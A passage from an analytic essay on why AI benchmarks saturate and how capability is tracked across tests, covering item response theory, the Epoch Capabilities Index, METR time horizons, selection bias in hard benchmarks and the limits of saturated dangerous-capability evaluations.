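| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 53.6 | 63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 94.2 | 46.6 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5 | 93.3 | 44.6 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 34.5 | – |

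The five models differ by up to 19 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and the best still scores 40 points below people. A score of 98.5% on a visual reasoning test therefore did not mean that any of the five had mastered visual reasoning.

Models' rankings carry over between tests better than their scores do. Across the twelve models scored on both ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Sixth Sense, the rank correlation is about 0.7. There are exceptions (GPT-5.6 Sol is fourth on ARC-AGI-2 and tenth on the other test), but a less saturated test still gives some information about abilities it doesn't directly measure. By contrast, Shrestha and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between results on CLEVR and on photographs. Their models were small networks built for one kind of image, whereas today's general models tend to improve at many things together.

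The two new tests differ from ARC-AGI in several ways at once. They use photographs instead of synthetic images, draw on everyday knowledge, require free-text answers and are graded strictly, so we can't tell from the comparison why their scores are lower. To find the cause, someone would have to recreate the shelf and the flag in a program like Blender and ask the models the same questions.

The two new scores aren't comparable with each other either. VIALS-AA counts a task only if the model solves it in all three attempts. Astra solves around three-quarters of the tasks at least once, so a more lenient rule would put it about 12 points higher. The results for Humanity's Sixth Sense date from early October, before GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out. Given what happened to ARC-AGI-3 between July and September, 53.6% is best read as an early-October score.

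### When to retire a test

A high score alone is a poor reason to retire a test. GSM8K's users moved on at about 95%, and the cleaned version later showed that some of the remaining errors were real model mistakes. Before dropping a test, its users should read a sample of the questions the best models still get wrong. If most of the errors come from faulty questions or partly hidden objects, further gains in the score won't mean much.

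They should also check whether a harder way of using the same questions still separates the models. Training on less data, withholding a setting of the generator, breaking down scores by question type and giving models less outside help have each revealed differences that the main score did not show, and all of them take less work than building a new benchmark. If those versions are saturated too, or if the models have trained so heavily on the generator's output that nobody can interpret the results, the test is of little further use for comparing leading models.

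By these standards, CLEVR's overall accuracy stopped being useful around 2018 for ranking the best models. Its scene graphs and programs are still useful, which is why CLOSURE and the adversarial game could build on them years later.

Announcing a retirement date or threshold in advance makes it harder to accuse organisers of dropping a test because they dislike who is winning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% and announced that 2026 would be the last year of official competition on that test, with the grand prize going to the top score in any case. Four teams passed the target. Organisers should also run the same models on both the old and new tests for a while, because otherwise nobody can connect the two sets of results.

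### Choosing only what models fail

Replacing each solved test with one that models fail can hide progress. ARC Prize says it looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A reader who follows only such tests will see people near 100% and AI near zero at every launch, however much AI has improved in between. These tests also leave out tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people.

Selecting questions that a model got wrong can also make later progress look larger than it is. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly each time, and its testers try 1,000 questions and keep the 200 or so it gets wrong. Its score on the new test is 0% by construction, but if the testers run the unchanged model again, it will get about 160 of the 200 right. At the other extreme, a model might fail the same 200 questions every time, in which case the testers have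 found a real weakness.

Current models lie somewhere in between. On VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro solves about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 45% every time, so its result changes between runs on roughly 30% of the tasks. A test built from the tasks it failed in a single run would include many that it can often solve.

ARC Prize has a fair reason to select hard questions. It wants to measure what still separates AI from people, and it would learn little from puzzles that every model solves. But that doesn't justify treating the resulting score as a measure of AI's general ability, which is an easy mistake to make when launch scores are low.

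Benchmark makers can remove much of the bias without giving up the hard questions. They can select questions using one set of runs and report scores from another, use models from several developers so that no single developer's models are at a disadvantage, and publish how many candidate questions they rejected and why. Keeping a random sample of the unfiltered questions in the test would help most, because it would show how the same models do on questions that weren't chosen to make them fail.

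## Tracking capability across tests that keep saturating

When a harder test replaces a saturated one, the scores on the two tests don't form a single record. CLEVR scores saturated in 2018, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost zero to the ceiling within 2026. Neither set of scores shows how much AI improved at visual reasoning in the years between.

Researchers track capability across saturating tests by estimating the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses ordinary benchmark scores, while METR's time horizons use how long tasks take people. Both have tracked AI progress after individual tests stopped being useful, but they still need tasks that the best models fail, and those are becoming scarce.

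### How a ceiling bends a trend

Suppose the best models' ability rises by one log-odds unit every year. We measure it with two tests, the second five units harder than the first.

| Year | Easy test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 73 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 88 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 95 | 12 |
| 4 | 98 | 27 |
| 5 | 99 | 50 |

The yearly gains on the easy test are 23, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, which makes it look as if progress is slowing. On the hard test, the gains are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 23 points. The score barely rises in the first two years, then goes from 12% to 50% in the last two, which looks like a breakthrough. Anyone who switched from the easy test to the hard one in year 3 would see the best score drop from 95% to 12%, even though the models were better than ever.

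Tier 4, the hardest part of the research organisation Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, saturated in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. In log-odds, the best score rose from −2.9 to 3.7. If that rise was steady, the score spent less than six months between 20% and 80%, the range in which a test separates models well. Two points can't show whether it was steady, and the revision makes them slightly less comparable. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks generally saturate in one to three years.

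### What one question can reveal

Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on a common scale. It comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and someone has to compare them. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

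Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes *b*. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability adds one unit of log-odds, as in the table above.

The formula also shows how much a single answer reveals about ability. If ability rises slightly, the chance of a correct answer rises at a rate of *a* *p*(1 − *p*). The random variation in the answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians define the information in a question as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

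$$I = \frac{[a\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

For a given slope, the information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly. This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. At *p* = 0.98 it is 0.0196, so the question provides about a thirteenth as much information.

| Chance of a correct answer | *p*(1 − *p*) | Questions needed to match 100 at 50% |
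|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |
| 99.8% | 0.0020 | 12,525 |

The same holds at the floor, since a question with a 2% chance of success is as uninformative as one with a 98% chance.

When a model scores 98% on a 500-question test, the test gives about as much information about its ability as 39 questions well matched to that ability. CLEVR's test set is so large that even at NS-VQA's score of 99.8%, it is equivalent to about 1,200 such questions, ignoring that ten questions share each image. By this measure, CLEVR still provides plenty of information about NS-VQA. But this estimate assumes that every question measures the same ability, and differences of a few tenths of a point near the top of CLEVR probably reflect vision more than reasoning.

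### Joining two tests

Two tests can share a scale if some models have taken both. For example, an old test has difficulty 0 and a new one has unknown difficulty, and we assume for now that both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 95% on the old test, which is about 3 in log-odds, and 27% on the new one, which is about −1. The new test is therefore about four units harder.

Model Y is then released, and its developer runs only the new test. Y scores 73%, or +1, which puts it two units above X. Model W, which is older than X, scored 50% on the old test. Y is five units above W, although the two have no test in common.

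The assumption about slopes can greatly change the estimated gap between models. Suppose a second linking model, Z, scores 88% on the old test (2 in log-odds) and 5% on the new one (−3). X and Z are one unit apart on the old test and two units apart on the new one, so the new test has a slope of 2. Y's lead over X is then one unit on the old test's scale instead of two. Detecting this difference in slope requires more than one linking model.

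The link between two tests is less reliable when the linking model scores near the ceiling of the old one. X scored 95% on the old test, but the estimated difficulty of the new test would differ by 0.7 units depending on whether X's true accuracy was 94% or 97%. If a linking model scored 99% on the old test but its true accuracy was 99.8%, the estimate would shift by 1.6 units. It is best to link two tests while some models still score in the middle of both, before the old one saturates.

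### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks in this way. They worked with a model's average score on each benchmark, because results for single questions are often unavailable. Their formula is the one above, with the benchmark in place of the question:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

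*C* is the model's capability, *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and *σ* is the S-shaped curve from the two-parameter formula. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers set the zero point by fixing the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0. They set the unit by fixing its slope at 1.

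On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers looked for a change of pace and found that the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in April 2024. A single benchmark could hardly have shown this, because a slowdown in its scores might be due to the ceiling, and a sudden rise might be due to the steep part of the curve.

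Epoch publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest values. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values, and compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4:

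| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A benchmark's slope largely determines how long it stays useful. Matching the paper's scale to Epoch's at the two anchor models converts 0.55 units a year to roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year. At that pace, the best models would cross ARC-AGI's useful range in about a year and WeirdML's in two to three years. A steep test like ARC-AGI is better for comparing similar models while they are in its range, but a shallower one like WeirdML can track progress for longer.

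The index has no maximum value, but it can't rate a model that has saturated nearly all of its benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for things like guessing. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no value until someone built harder ones.

The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem, because nearly all scores on them are close to zero, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues warned that their method probably overestimates how hard such tests are. In late 2025 they placed the hardest benchmarks well beyond the best models. One of their examples, FrontierMath Tier 4, stopped being very hard for the best models less than a year later. Faster progress may explain some of that, but the warning looks justified.

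### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is the time a person needs, and the model usually works several times faster.

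The calculation resembles item response theory, except that the difficulty comes from a stopwatch. For a task that takes people time *t*, METR's original method assumes that the log-odds of success are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

so each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by *β*. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero.

A horizon has no upper limit like the 100% cap on accuracy, but measuring a long one requires tasks of that length. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks, the longest in the collection. Its log-odds of success fall from 2.2 to 1.1 over three doublings of task length, so they should reach zero (50% success) after three more, at 64 hours. If the model solved 70% of the eight-hour tasks, the same calculation would give 30 hours, and at 80% it would give 280. A sample of 31 eight-hour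 tasks would be too small to distinguish these cases, because the standard error of the success rate would be about eight points.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In February, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly saturated the enlarged collection. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking the specific number literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older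 models' by less.

METR's update of November 2026 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models still do poorly on some of the new tasks. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks leave plenty of room for higher scores, but people have to judge the results, and a panel's judgement is noisier than an automatic check.

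Other horizon measurements hit the same limit. *Think Fast* used a collection of tasks to estimate what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and predicted a horizon of seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the collection in 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its horizon between eight minutes and an hour.

### Levels, trends and equal steps

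The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length could change the slope. If METR's strongest professionals worked on the hardest tasks, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

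Time horizons can also double steadily while capability improves unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate, rather than assume, how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises roughly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement within the flat range could look like a large one. Today's best models are well beyond that range, so this casts more doubt on the older part of the chart than on the recent part.

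*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this objection to every measure of AI. One degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale, but nothing guarantees that units of ability are equal in this way. If one student's chance of outscoring another on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two increases are equal in log-odds but needn't be equal gains in mathematical ability. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of each step.

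The objection is right about what the numbers can't prove. It also applies to the example at the start of this section, where growth was steady by definition. It matters less for comparisons that don't depend on the size of a step, such as which of two models is ahead, than for claims that progress has "accelerated", which do. Ho and colleagues found some support for their scale in its agreement with METR's, since capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). But both measures lean towards tasks that a program can check, and developers train hardest on those, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

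Some critics doubt that either scale matches useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI values with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The gap is probably due partly to the extrapolation and partly to the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR itself warns that a two-hour horizon describes what a newcomer with little context could do in two hours, and that horizons differ greatly between fields.

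### What a narrow visual test adds

The ECI reduces a model's capabilities to one number. General capability accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The rest is partly noise and partly specialisation. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while several Claude models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. In much the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

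This remainder makes a visual test useful to someone who already has the index. On ARC-AGI's curve from Epoch's table, a model at ECI 150 should score about 72%. If it scores 55%, it matches a typical model at ECI 146.4, so its ability on this test lags its general ability by 3.6 ECI points, or about three months of progress at the earlier pace. Epoch AI uses the same principle to report separate indices for fields such as mathematics.

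The method fails once the test saturates. A model at ECI 165 with the same 3.6-point weakness would score 96.6% instead of the expected 98.4%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to less than two, which a few mislabelled answers could hide. For this reason, Epoch calculates an index for a field only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. CLEVR could not contribute much to such an index today, but Humanity's Sixth Sense could.

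It would also be hard to add the CLEVR models to the record. MAC and NS-VQA can't answer coding or general-knowledge questions, and today's general models would mostly score near the top of CLEVR. The most plausible way to connect the two groups is through photograph benchmarks such as GQA, which both can attempt. But the old models, unlike many of the new ones, would have trained on the benchmark's training questions, so differences in score would reflect preparation as well as ability.

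Too little overlap also causes problems for current models. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been run on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A model can score differently on the two scales even if both are sound.

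The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any questions. An index built from many mathematics tests and few visual ones will mostly measure mathematics.

### When a test is supposed to rule out danger

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or doing AI research without supervision. Many of these tests use a simplified version of the dangerous task. If a model fails, it almost certainly can't do the real task, and the company can release it with lighter safeguards. Once models score near the maximum, the test can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, but it can't confirm it either, because the real task may be much harder.

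According to the system card (the safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomous AI research, and these tests no longer helped to rule out the next level of risk. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. The survey question was more relevant than the tests, but the survey was small and its respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

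METR's outside measurement could not fill the gap. The upper end of its interval for Opus 4.6, which matters most for a decision of this kind, was 66 hours. Understanding AI explains that METR estimates a model's ability by finding tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

Anthropic has since tied one of its safety thresholds to a trend instead of a score. Under its policy of July 2026, the threshold is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. A trend can't saturate the way a test does, but it is harder to measure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied Anthropic with unusual access and concluded that progress was running at about twice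 its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this to mean that the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

With an interval that wide, both readings are defensible. Ho and colleagues found that, in simulations with moderate noise, an index like theirs usually took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. They recommended using it to prompt a closer look. METR did look more closely, but outsiders can check only part of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most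 informative.

### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and how a neural network's victory on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it. Thousands of researchers tuned their models against the same test questions for years, which, according to the textbook, should have made the scores meaningless.

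Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring their performance. The best evidence comes from ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a large set of models, so the published scores poorly predicted accuracy even on very similar images. But the models ranked in almost the same order, so the old scores were still useful for choosing the best one.

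On this view, readers should ask which model is ahead instead of what 98% means, but near a test's ceiling, rankings become unreliable before scores do. MAC and TbD both clearly answer about 99% of CLEVR's questions correctly, but their scores are too close to show which is better. Rankings also carry over only between similar tests. Shrestha and colleagues tested six models on both CLEVR and photographs, and the models' ranks on the two were nearly unrelated.

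A ranking can also reflect how well models were prepared for the test. Hardt, with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner, found that much of the apparent lead of newer language models over older ones on two popular benchmarks came from training on material that resembled the tests. They proposed training every model on the same such material before comparing them. This is fair when the material is scarce, but CLEVR's generator can produce as much as anyone wants, so most models would reach 99% and the scores would again be too close to the maximum to separate them.

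Some decisions depend on a model's absolute ability rather than its rank. A company trying to rule out a dangerous ability gains little from learning that its model ranks third, and an employer can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.
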